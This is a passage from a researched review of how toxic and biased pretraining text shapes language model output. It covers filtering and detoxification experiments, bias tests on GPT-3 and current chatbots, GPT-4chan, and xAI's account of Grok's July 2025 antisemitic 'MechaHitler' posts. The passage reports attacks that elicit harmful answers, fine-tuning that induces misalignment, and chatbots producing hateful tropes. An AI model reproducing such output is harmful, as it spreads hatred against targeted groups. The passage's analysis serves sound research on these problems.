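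Rewriting the toxic sentences with a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, reduced bias only a little, perhaps because the rewritten sentences carried that model's own biases. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that the competition's organisers have since released a detoxified corpus.

However, models can also learn biased behaviour from text that isn't biased. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers fine-tuned several models, which means they trained finished models further on a small, specific dataset. The models carried behaviour from the training examples over to situations where it was inappropriate, and failures on a test of gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Checking each training document for bias would not have prevented this, because every example was unobjectionable in its own context.

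### Adding 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether including some toxic text in the training data could make a model easier to detoxify later. They trained versions of Olmo-1B on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from zero to 25%, and they trained each version twice.

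Li and colleagues' hypothesis is about how a model stores concepts, which researchers often treat as directions in the model's internal space. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for politics, then pushing the model away from toxicity will also make it worse at discussing politics. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement. For a concept *i* with direction *v*ᵢ, it is the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*, where each *v* has length 1. It ranges from 0, when there is no overlap, to 1, when two concepts share a line.

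Some overlap is unavoidable if there are more concepts than dimensions. With *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, at least one concept must have an entanglement of √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)) or more. Li and colleagues built a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, for which the minimum is 0.43. A concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and the gap closed as they added examples of it.

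The toy model has much less room for its concepts than a real model does. With the 1,024 dimensions that Li and colleagues give for Olmo-1B, the formula's minimum entanglement never exceeds about 0.03, however many concepts there are. Actual entanglement can be far higher than this minimum, but the toy result alone is weak evidence about language models.

Simple classifiers that used Olmo-1B's internal activity were better at detecting toxic text if the model had trained on 4chan. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but it was noticeably larger in some parts of the model.

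The main test was whether including 4chan data in training made the model easier to detoxify. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose data was 10% 4chan. Perspective scores toxicity from 0 to 100. "TG" is ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, and "RTP" is RealToxicityPrompts. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on good answers, and DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers.

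| Method | C4 only: TG | C4 only: RTP | C4 only: loss | With 4chan: TG | With 4chan: RTP | With 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
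| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Before detoxification, the model trained with 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the C4 model. After any of the treatments, it was the less toxic of the two. The gain was largest with DPO and steering and small with supervised fine-tuning.

The same steering strength damages the 4chan model's general ability more than the C4 model's, so it is fairer to compare them at similar loss. The closest match is between the 4chan model with medium steering (2.85) and the C4 model with strong steering (2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO results are therefore stronger evidence for adding 4chan data, because toxicity fell on both tests with almost no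 further damage to general ability.

Toxicity after steering rose again when 4chan text made up more than about 10% of the training data. Li and colleagues also attacked the C4 and 4chan models with automatically generated prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, they succeeded 46% of the time on the C4 model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. The gap between the two steered models is 15 prompts out of 200, which could be chance.

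The benefit from adding some 4chan posts also doesn't show that leaving Common Crawl's toxic pages unfiltered would help. C4's filter had already removed most pages with listed words, and the added posts came from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where abuse is much more concentrated than in the text a crawler would normally collect.

### Rewriting harmful pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the information in harmful pages while removing the harm. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. They rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 in an educational style. From pages that scored 4 or 5, they made conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned these into articles with a moral lesson.

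After pretraining, they trained the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and at that point nearly all attacks failed on every model. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. Adding the new text one type at a time gave these results:

- With the original text, 38.8% of attacks succeeded.
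- With only the text that scored 0, 43.8% succeeded.
- With the rewritten text added, the rate fell to 33.6%.
- With the refusals added as well, it fell to 25.1%.
- With the moral lessons added too, it fell to 20.0%.

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model needs some exposure to unsafe material to learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but keeping only text that scored 0 also removes a lot of mild discussion of sensitive subjects. This filter removes far more than one that drops only the most abusive few percent of pages, and a milder filter might not have raised the rate at all.

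They also put a warning marker in unsafe passages during pretraining, which lowered the rate to about 8%. When the model writes an answer, a search procedure drops the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to that marker. Introducing the marker only in later training left the rate at about 30%, which suggests the timing matters.

Rewriting can lose or distort facts. One published example turns a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The part shown leaves out the place and year and adds trees that the caption does not mention.

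### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the unwanted parts of each document. If a news article contains one paragraph of medical advice, a document filter has to keep or delete the whole article, while a token filter can hide just that paragraph. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and did not test the method on toxic text.

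The researchers filtered medical tokens in two ways. In one, the model could read the tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. Filtering whole documents had an effect equivalent to about 30 times less computation. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

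Replacing the medical tokens with placeholders also made the largest model easier to control. After training to refuse health questions, it refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered other questions. After the same training, the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford have a good explanation for the apparent conflict between the success with placeholders and the finding that models need toxic text to recognise toxicity. A model that has never seen medical vocabulary can refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, but it can't identify toxic text this way because toxic text is mostly made of familiar words. In support of this, the filtered models could tell medical text from other text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

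By the same reasoning, token filtering might work fairly well for slurs, many of which are distinctive words, but it would probably do little about a sentence that says in ordinary words that members of a religion should leave the country.

### Training on toxic text after pretraining

Training an existing model further takes much less compute than pretraining a new one. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) describes training GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents and, for comparison, on toxic ones. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes training a small model on hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, as one step in a method for cleaning text. Neither experiment isolates profanity, and 4chan posts mix swearing with slurs and hatred, so it remains unclear whether friendly swearing in a corpus does any harm beyond making a model swear.

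Further training needs careful controls, because almost any new text can change a model. *UniDetox* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on specially designed text from GPT-2 XL made three models with about 7 billion parameters less toxic. Ordinary text from GPT-2 XL also had a detoxifying effect on other models, so the special design can't be credited with the whole improvement.

Fine-tuning can also undo the benefits of careful pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models whose pretraining text about AI was unfiltered, filtered or enriched with examples of good behaviour. Some behaved much better than others before fine-tuning, but all gave similarly extreme answers after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. Maini and colleagues' models kept more of the benefit, but they were fine-tuned on harmless mathematics. *Not All Misalignment Is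 Alike* (2026), which compares 13 fine-tuning datasets, reports that measured rates of this kind of damage depend on the dataset, the model and the judge.

### Remove the text or keep it

In every experiment that measured the effect of toxic pretraining text on a base model, more toxic text generally led to more toxic output (Welbl and colleagues; Longpre and colleagues; Li and colleagues). Developers who favour removal can point to this result. Removal also doesn't depend on later training, which a user with access to the model's parameters can reverse.

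The argument for keeping toxic text in the training data is that hardly anyone uses a base model directly. Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text during pretraining and curb toxic output afterwards. Li and colleagues' DPO results support that advice. The losses for minority dialects and topics are another reason to be careful with filters.

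These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers tested models at different stages and used different measures. Adding 4chan text made Li and colleagues' model more toxic before detoxification but less toxic after it, so both sides can cite that experiment. Welbl and colleagues scored the rudeness of continuations, while Maini and colleagues counted the harmful requests a model agreed to carry out. A model could easily do well on one measure and badly on the other.

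The two approaches can also be combined. Maini and colleagues removed the worst pages in their original form and used them to write refusals. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered sexual and other "not safe for work" content out of the pretraining data, then trained a separate model on safety and merged its behaviour into the final model.

If a model will be released without further training, the evidence favours removing toxic text, preferably with a classifier that has been checked on minority dialects. The evidence is much less clear for a chatbot that receives extensive later training. None of these experiments compares a model trained on ordinary web text with one trained on a moderately filtered version after both have received the full later training of a commercial chatbot.

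### What small models cannot show

The largest models in these pretraining experiments are about one twenty-fifth the size of GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. The gap in training data can be even wider. Li and colleagues used about 20 billion tokens of C4, while Olmo 3 trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, nearly 300 times as many.

A filtered corpus can still contain a lot of toxic text. If 0.1% of Olmo 3's training tokens were toxic after filtering, the model would train on about 6 billion toxic tokens, compared with the roughly 2 billion 4chan tokens used to train Li and colleagues' best model. If learning to recognise toxicity depends on the number of examples, a large model may get enough of them from what its filter misses, and adding more would be pointless. If it depends on their share of the corpus, the results for small models may carry over to larger ones. No experiment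 here distinguishes between these possibilities.

Model size could also change the results in either direction. *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training* (2025) cites several studies in which smaller models tended to be less toxic, so tests on small models may understate the problem. However, larger models may need fewer toxic examples to recognise toxicity. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, token filtering made small models worse at identifying medical text, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. It is unknown whether the same happens with hate speech, because its words are mostly familiar and the difficulty is in interpreting their meaning.

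## Abusive and biased output from released models

Tests of released models cover far larger systems than the retraining experiments do, including some that the public uses. But outside researchers can't retrain GPT-3 or Grok on cleaner text, so how much they can learn about the training data from a test depends on what else could have shaped the output.

### Twenty-five continuations of one prompt

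*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) tested models that had little or no training after pretraining. The researchers scored sentences from OpenWebText for toxicity with Perspective and took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, so that toxic sentences were well represented. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and the table shows how often at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or more.

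| Model | Training text | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | Books | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | Pages linked from Reddit | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | Common Crawl, Reddit links, books, Wikipedia | 50% | 87% |
| CTRL, web setting | Mixed | 50% | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia setting | Mixed | 44% | 82% |

A figure of 50% means that between 2.7% and 50% of the continuations were toxic. The rate is lowest if every continuation had the same chance *p* of being toxic. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would then be 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵, which reaches 50% when *p* is 2.7%. The average rate is higher if some prompts are riskier than others, and would be 50% if half the prompts always led to toxic text and the other half never did.

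GPT-1 had the highest rates although its training text was books. Like the books in The Pile, they contained a lot of toxic text.

The paper explains that CTRL is a single model that takes a label for the kind of text to write, so its Wikipedia version has the same training data as its other version. Yet the paper also describes the Wikipedia version as trained only on Wikipedia, and calls it surprising that this version did little better than the other models when given prompts. That result is weak evidence of how a model trained only on Wikipedia would behave. Without a prompt, the Wikipedia version was much less toxic than the other models. The prompts came from web pages, which may have pulled the output back towards the style of the web.

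The paper's best evidence that data matters comes from further training. GPT-2's rate on non-toxic prompts fell from 48% to 23% after more training on non-toxic documents, and rose to 77% after more training on toxic ones. Preventing GPT-2 from writing any word on the Shutterstock list, which C4 also used, only reduced the rate from 48% to 43%, so most toxic continuations apparently didn't depend on a listed word.

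In all five models, 1,225 prompts led to at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but others were innocuous and ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". An opening quotation mark makes the model likely to continue with speech, and people swear more in speech than in news prose.

The researchers also ran Perspective on the training text, and it rated 2.1% of the documents in OpenWebText as toxic and 4.3% of those in the corpus OpenAI built for GPT-2. OpenAI's corpus had the higher rate even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit communities.

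At least 212,000 OpenWebText documents, or about 3%, came from links posted in communities that Reddit had banned or quarantined (restricted access to). Matching the two corpora showed that GPT-2's training data included at least 40,000 documents shared on r/The_Donald and 4,000 shared on r/WhiteRights. These documents are web pages that users linked to, not users' own posts, so some are presumably ordinary news articles. Even so, documents shared in these communities were substantially more toxic than the rest.

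Few studies examine both a model and its training corpus, and finding toxic text in both doesn't prove that one caused the other. Perspective's toxicity scores were also less reliable on the models' writing. They had a correlation of 0.83 with the researchers' own judgements on 100 web documents, but only 0.65 on 100 texts by GPT-2.

### Jobs and religions in GPT-3

OpenAI reported tests of GPT-3 for bias in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model. For 388 occupations, OpenAI gave the model an opening such as "The detective was a" and compared how likely it was to continue with a male word such as "man" or a female word such as "woman". Male words were more likely for 83% of the occupations. "Midwife", "nurse", "receptionist" and "housekeeper" were among the exceptions.

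OpenAI summarised the bias as the average of log(*P*(female) / *P*(male)) over the occupations. The average was −1.11 for the plain sentence, −2.14 for sentences like "The competent detective was a" and −1.15 for sentences like "The incompetent detective was a". If these are natural logarithms, male words were typically about 3 times as likely as female words in the plain sentence and 8.5 times as likely after "competent".

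The result resembles the pattern in Dolma, where most occupations appeared more often with words for men, but OpenAI did not publish a similar count for GPT-3's own corpus. Some of the bias toward "man" may also come from stock phrases such as "was a man of few words", which would favour "man" whatever the occupation. On a different test, which asked whom a pronoun referred to, GPT-3 was right more often for women (81.7%) than for men (76.7%) when the answer was the person with the named job.

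OpenAI also generated 800 continuations for each of several openings, such as "She was very" and "Christians are". "Beautiful" appeared 158 times with female pronouns, while the average for the words counted was about 24. The ten words most skewed towards Islam included "terrorism" as well as "pillars", "fasting" and "prophet". The list for atheism had both "correct" and "arrogant", and the one for Judaism had "smartest" and "racists". An opening like "Christians are" invites a generalisation, so these lists could be quite different from how GPT-3 mentions religion in passing.

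In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) ran the prompt "Two Muslims walked into a" through GPT-3 100 times, and 66 of the completions contained a word or phrase from a list of violent terms. When the prompt named other religious groups instead, the next highest rate was about 15%, for Christians. The weapons and settings varied, so GPT-3 was not just repeating a few headlines. It still produced violent completions when the prompt said the two Muslims had walked into a mosque "to worship peacefully".

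The opening is unusual because, as *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) points out, it is a common way to begin a joke. The keyword method can also mislabel completions. Its list includes "shot" and accepts partial matches, so it would count one of the published completions, in which two men order "two shots of vodka", as violent. But the same error would occur in completions about Christians or Buddhists, so false matches are unlikely to explain much of the gap between 66% and 15%.

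In two other tests, GPT-3 also associated Muslims with violence. When Abid and colleagues prompted it to complete the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to", it produced "terrorist" or a related word 23% of the time. The most notable stereotype for "Jewish" was "money", at 5%. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 to turn short photo captions into longer stories. The stories were usually funny or poignant, but they became violent when the caption mentioned Muslim dress such as a headscarf.

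Putting a compliment before the prompt reduced the share of violent completions from 66% to 46% across 50 positive adjectives, and to 20% with the six best. "Calm" made no significant difference, while "hard-working" and "luxurious" worked well, apparently because they changed the subject. After "Muslims are luxurious", the stories were often about expensive meals. The association with violence was presumably still in the model, since the researchers had changed only the prompt.

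GPT-3 had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so its association between Muslims and violence almost certainly came from pretraining. The tests can't show which pages produced the association, since it could come from hostile forum posts or from accurate news reports about attacks.

### Why the corpus can't be read off the output

Even a base model's output depends partly on how the researcher samples tokens. Many systems have a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a sentence about a Muslim man can continue in only two ways, and the model gives the violent continuation a probability of 20%. At a temperature of 1, the violent continuation appears in 20% of outputs. At 0.5, it appears in 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.8²), or about 6%. With greedy decoding, where the program always takes the most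 likely token, it never appears.

Decoding settings can also make a likely continuation appear more often than its probability. A continuation with a probability of 60% would appear in 69% of outputs at a temperature of 0.5 and in all of them with greedy decoding. Abid and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. *RealToxicityPrompts* used a method that discards the least likely tokens, which together make up about a tenth of the total probability, so its models could rarely have produced an unlikely slur.

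Later training makes it harder to trace a model's output to its training corpus. OpenAI retrained GPT-3 with human ratings to make InstructGPT, partly to reduce offensive output. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) repeated the "walked into a" test on InstructGPT with 1,200 completions and found few violent ones and only a weak bias against Muslims. The researchers had also tightened the method by reading the completions that contained violent keywords to check whether the people in the prompt committed the crime.

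They then replaced the word "Muslims" with invented full names, combining first and last names common among Muslims, and did the same for other religions. The rate of violent completions rose several-fold. The names also led to more violent completions for other groups, perhaps because stories about named strangers are often crime reports, but the bias against Muslims was significant. Training had evidently changed what the model wrote after the word "Muslims" without removing the association between Muslim-sounding names and violence.

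When prompts used the word "Muslims", ChatGPT was much more biased than InstructGPT, though less biased than the original GPT-3. When prompts used names, it produced violent text about as often as InstructGPT. According to the paper's abstract, ChatGPT's bias was many times stronger whatever the prompt, but the results section doesn't support this. If researchers had tested only InstructGPT with the word "Muslims", they could easily have concluded that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

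### HAVOC

Mendu and colleagues used base models, which had not been trained as chatbots, for HAVOC, a test they published in 2025 alongside their counts of harmful web pages. They took 10,376 passages from pages in Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, and used a language model to cut each one at the point most likely to lead to a toxic continuation. Six models then continued each passage for 200 tokens with greedy decoding: Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Mistral 7B.

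The judge was TTP, the GPT-4o prompt from the same study, and it labelled 26.7% of the results toxic. This is an average over the six models, so it describes about 62,000 outputs, not the 10,376 that the paper's introduction implies. The rate depended strongly on the opening:

- If the opening was safe, 9.6% of the results were toxic.
- If it was safe or only discussed a harmful subject, 12.3% were toxic.
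- If it was already toxic, 76.2% were toxic.

Since these figures average 26.7%, about 23% of the openings must have been toxic, and those openings must have produced nearly two thirds of the toxic results. TTP also assessed the opening and the continuation together, so a mild continuation of a toxic opening could still count as toxic.

"Toxic" here covers more than abuse. One example is a passage accusing microwave manufacturers of ignoring their ovens' effects on health. Hate and violence accounted for only 3.7% of all outputs, less than half the rate for sexual content (8.0%). TTP's labels can also be strange. Another example labelled "toxic" is a claim about microwaves and cancer followed by a remark that European women are reserved.

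HAVOC is therefore a stress test and does not estimate how often these models write something harmful in normal use. It reflects the training corpus more directly than a chatbot test does, because the models had no later training and were continuing real web pages. Rates were also similar across models from three companies, as one would expect if they had all learned from similar text. But the companies don't publish their corpora, and using the same openings and judge would also make the results more alike. A useful baseline would be how often the original pages became toxic after the point where they were cut, because a model that matched that rate would be imitating the web accurately.

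### Current chat models

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six chatbots between August and October 2025. *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covers more than 25,000 chats in five formats, from survey questions to image interpretation. Anthropic's Claude scored highest, at 80 out of 100. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored lowest, at 21, according to *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots* in Tom's Guide. The others were ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek.

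The chatbots were better at rejecting old claims about Jews, such as that they control the media, than at countering extremist material. They did worst when ADL asked them to summarise documents. Some summaries set out the arguments for a hateful theory without any warning or rebuttal. A faithful summary of an antisemitic document will contain antisemitic claims, so this part of the score depends on whether the chatbot adds a comment. Whether it does depends mostly on later training and instructions, so this part of the score provides almost no evidence about the corpus.

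Some chatbots also wrote antisemitic material, including YouTube scripts in which a character blames economic collapses on "Jewish-controlled central banks". A model probably learned that trope in pretraining, but it would also need to know the trope to refute it. The six companies have access to much the same public web, so the spread in their scores, from 21 to 80, probably comes more from differences in later training, instructions and private data than from public web text. The scores also reflect ADL's definitions, which count some hostility to Zionism as antisemitism.

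Tests in English may understate the problem in other languages. ADL also tested chatbots in Persian, and every one was worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism than in English, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *ADL: World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian*. The cause could be differences between the Persian and English pretraining text or less safety training in Persian, but the comparison can't distinguish between them.

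Religious bias gets less attention than other kinds of bias, according to a survey cited in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026). In one of the studies it reviews, versions of Llama and Mistral stereotyped Eastern religions and refused unusually often to answer questions about Judaism and Islam. Refusals hide a model's associations, so a model that often refuses to discuss a group can appear not to stereotype it. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* itself examines whether chatbots leave religion out when people ask everyday ethical questions, an omission that a search for offensive output would not detect.

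*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) warns that subtle bias can in some contexts do at least as much harm as open bias, because people may blame themselves for unfair treatment. It also cites evidence that models over-represent Western secular views in factual answers about religion and morals.

*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the religions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, assigned to people described by gender or race. The assignments by gender leaned strongly secular. Of 50 men, 96% had no religion, 4% were Buddhist and none were Christian. Of 50 women, 86% had no religion, 10% were Buddhist and 2% were Christian. The effect sizes imply that the study compared the men with a population about 67% Christian and 27% unaffiliated, similar to that of the United States.

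A web corpus probably wouldn't contain so few Christian men. The pattern more likely comes from later training that discourages assumptions about people's faith, or from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely answer, though the test can't confirm either. The model refused every time the prompt specified a white person. The sample is also too small to draw conclusions about minority religions. None of the 50 men were Muslim, but the confidence interval runs up to 7.1%, well above the roughly 1% of the comparison population who are Muslim.

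### GPT-4chan

GPT-4chan shows an unusually clear link between training data and output. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning YouTuber, fine-tuned EleutherAI's open model GPT-J on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He then used the model to run bots that posted thousands of messages on the same board, in the board's usual abusive style.

GPT-4chan differs from GPT-J only in its additional training, so anyone with both models can see the effect of that training by giving them the same prompts and looking for consistent differences in their answers. But the bots' posts on the board also depended on context, because the threads they replied to were often already hateful. Most base models, like most people, would write something nastier when continuing such a thread than when continuing a recipe.

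The case also provides little evidence about ordinary web text, where such posts are far rarer, or about adding them during pretraining, which made Li and colleagues' model easier to detoxify.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok answers users on X (formerly Twitter). On July 8, 2025, it began to post praise of Hitler, call itself "MechaHitler" and suggest that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white activism. It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to a letter from US senators to Musk (Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025)).

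The first suspected cause was a public instruction to Grok. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that over the preceding weekend xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, and that it removed the line that Tuesday. xAI had also added an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, according to PBS's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X*. On July 9, Musk attributed the output to Grok being too compliant with users.

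xAI gave a fuller account on July 12, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. An update late on July 7 had brought back a set of old instructions, and they stayed active for 16 hours. xAI tested versions of the instructions to find the cause and blamed three lines. They told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. As a result, Grok copied the hatred in the threads it joined. None of the three is the "politically incorrect" line that xAI had deleted on July 8.

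xAI said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model" and did not blame training data, according to the statement quoted in Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler*. On the same day, however, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem with instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025)).

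Musk's complaint was partly about political slant, since he was describing how hard it was to avoid both "MechaHitler" and a left-wing chatbot. He had also made it in June, before the incident. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) reported that he proposed using Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and retraining on the result, because he said models trained on uncorrected data contained too much garbage.

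The two accounts address different questions, and xAI's explains only why the posts began on July 8. Changing the instructions while keeping the model the same is a sensible way to find that out, although xAI did not publish detailed results. But it can't show that the training data was harmless, because every test used the same model. An instruction to be blunt and match the tone of a thread contains no antisemitic phrases, so Grok must have got those phrases from its training text, the thread or a search.

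Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University who used to work at Twitter, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a model can imitate hateful text from its pretraining data. He thought a change in training was a more likely cause than the "politically incorrect" line in Grok's instructions, though he said this before xAI's full statement. He also considered whether posts on X, which xAI uses as training data, had become more hateful under Musk, but said that nobody could tell without seeing the data.

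Grok 4, the next version, repeated the name "MechaHitler" a few days later for another reason. It has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the meme and gave that as its answer, according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). Filtering the pretraining corpus would not have prevented this, because the text came from a live search.

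## What developers have said about their own data

xAI and Musk explained Grok's antisemitic posts after the event. Most of what developers disclose about offensive training data appears earlier, in documents they publish with a dataset or a model. In a datasheet, they answer a standard list of questions about a dataset, such as who collected it and whether it might offend people. A model card covers a model's intended uses and known faults, and a system card does the same for a deployed system and its safeguards. Many developers also publish a technical report, a long paper on how they built the model.

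Developers' documents about their own data are good evidence of what the developers knew and were willing to publish, especially when the information makes the product look worse. The documents are weaker evidence about causes, since developers rarely retrain a model to check their explanations. Omissions are the hardest to interpret, because a developer that writes nothing about offensive text may still have filtered it.

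### The argument for leaving offensive text in The Pile

EleutherAI's volunteers built The Pile without funding. Gao and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seriously documented a dataset meant for training very large language models. They noted that OpenAI had discussed the ethics of GPT-3 but not of its training data. They chose to "document rather than eliminate potentially concerning aspects" of The Pile because it was meant for general-purpose models, and text that is unsuitable for one use may be necessary for another. Training a hate speech detector, for instance, requires examples of hate speech.

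The Pile's developers made exceptions for two sources, which they left out because of their content. The US Congressional Record, which covers debates in Congress since 1800, contained a large amount of extremely racist material. Literotica, a site for erotic fiction, contained stereotypes they objected to, including racial fetishes. They had already downloaded and processed it, but thought it needed more careful checking than they had given the other sources. They had also left out fan fiction for practical reasons, so Literotica would have been the only short fiction in The Pile and its biases would have counted for more.

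These choices are not entirely consistent. The Pile includes Project Gutenberg books from before 1919, many of which presumably contain the same prejudices that politicians held at the time. Excluding a whole source is also imprecise, because it removed speeches against segregation as well as those in favour, while racist pages from Common Crawl could stay.

Gao and colleagues argued for keeping most offensive text. They reasoned that a corpus large enough to train a powerful model will almost inevitably contain text that promotes hateful stereotypes. Nobody wants the model to write such text, but they believed that "attacking this problem from the training set side is unproductive" and leads researchers away from the best solutions. They compared the model to a person who reads something racist but does not immediately adopt its views and can decide to reject them. In their view, a model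 with the same ability could safely learn from "dirtier" data and use it to better understand what not to write.

Gao and colleagues did not claim that such a model existed. They conceded that "the technology is not yet at this stage", although other researchers had recently used human judgements to train models to write better summaries. They gave this limitation as the reason for their editorial decisions, so the exclusions were a stopgap and don't contradict their argument.

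The comparison with a human reader is imperfect because an adult who reads a racist article already has values and knowledge to judge it by, while a base model starts with neither. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting the article's next word whether or not the article is true. A chatbot has to get its judgement from later training, so the argument is stronger for chatbots than for base models that people use as they are. The retraining experiments also support this.

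The argument is also stronger for hate speech than for bias. A reader can recognise a racist claim and reject it. But someone who reads a thousand accurate news reports in which every engineer is a man may come to expect engineers to be men, even though the reports contain no false claim to reject. If a model learns in a similar way, being able to recognise and ignore racist text would do little to correct that expectation.

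### The datasheet and the GPT-J card

A year after The Pile's release, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) published *Datasheet for the Pile*, which includes the standard question of whether the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening. They answered "probably" for 20 of the 22 sources and "probably not" for GitHub code and a set of mathematics problems. They considered it impractical to search all 211 million documents systematically. Such brief answers are little help to a developer deciding which sources to use, and the profanity scores that Gao and colleagues had published for each source are much more useful.

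Biderman and colleagues knew of no confidential data in The Pile but thought there might be some. They expected it to contain sensitive details, such as people's religious beliefs or criminal history, but did not know how many. Nobody had notified the people concerned or analysed how the dataset might affect them. The dataset had no formal ethics review because EleutherAI had no review board.

The datasheet template asks whether individuals can be identified from the data, and Biderman and colleagues answered "Not applicable" for the Pile. That answer is hard to understand, because real people's names appear in the Pile's court opinions, its Wikipedia articles and the about 517,000 emails that US investigators collected from the energy company Enron during a fraud inquiry.

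EleutherAI trained GPT-J on The Pile, which the model's Hugging Face card, *GPT-J 6B*, describes as "known to contain profanity, lewd, and otherwise abrasive language". The developers say that offensive output may appear without warning and advise users to have a person select or filter the output before releasing it. They do not intend the model for deployment without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation.

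This extends to the model the policy of documenting offensive content rather than removing it. The developer describes the risk, and whoever deploys the model has to deal with it. That is reasonable if deployers read the model card and act on it, but nothing forces them to. Kilcher, for example, ran bots on 4chan using a version of GPT-J that he had deliberately made more abusive.

### What OpenAI, Meta and Hugging Face admitted

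OpenAI published its warnings about GPT-2 in stages during 2019. In the fullest account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) attributed the model's biases to both the training data and researchers' choices, such as which language to work in. They found that GPT-2 strongly associated "criminal" with men and "God" with Christianity. They found no significant difference in gender, racial or religious bias between the two largest versions. OpenAI released a list of the 1,000 most common sources in the training data, but not the data itself.

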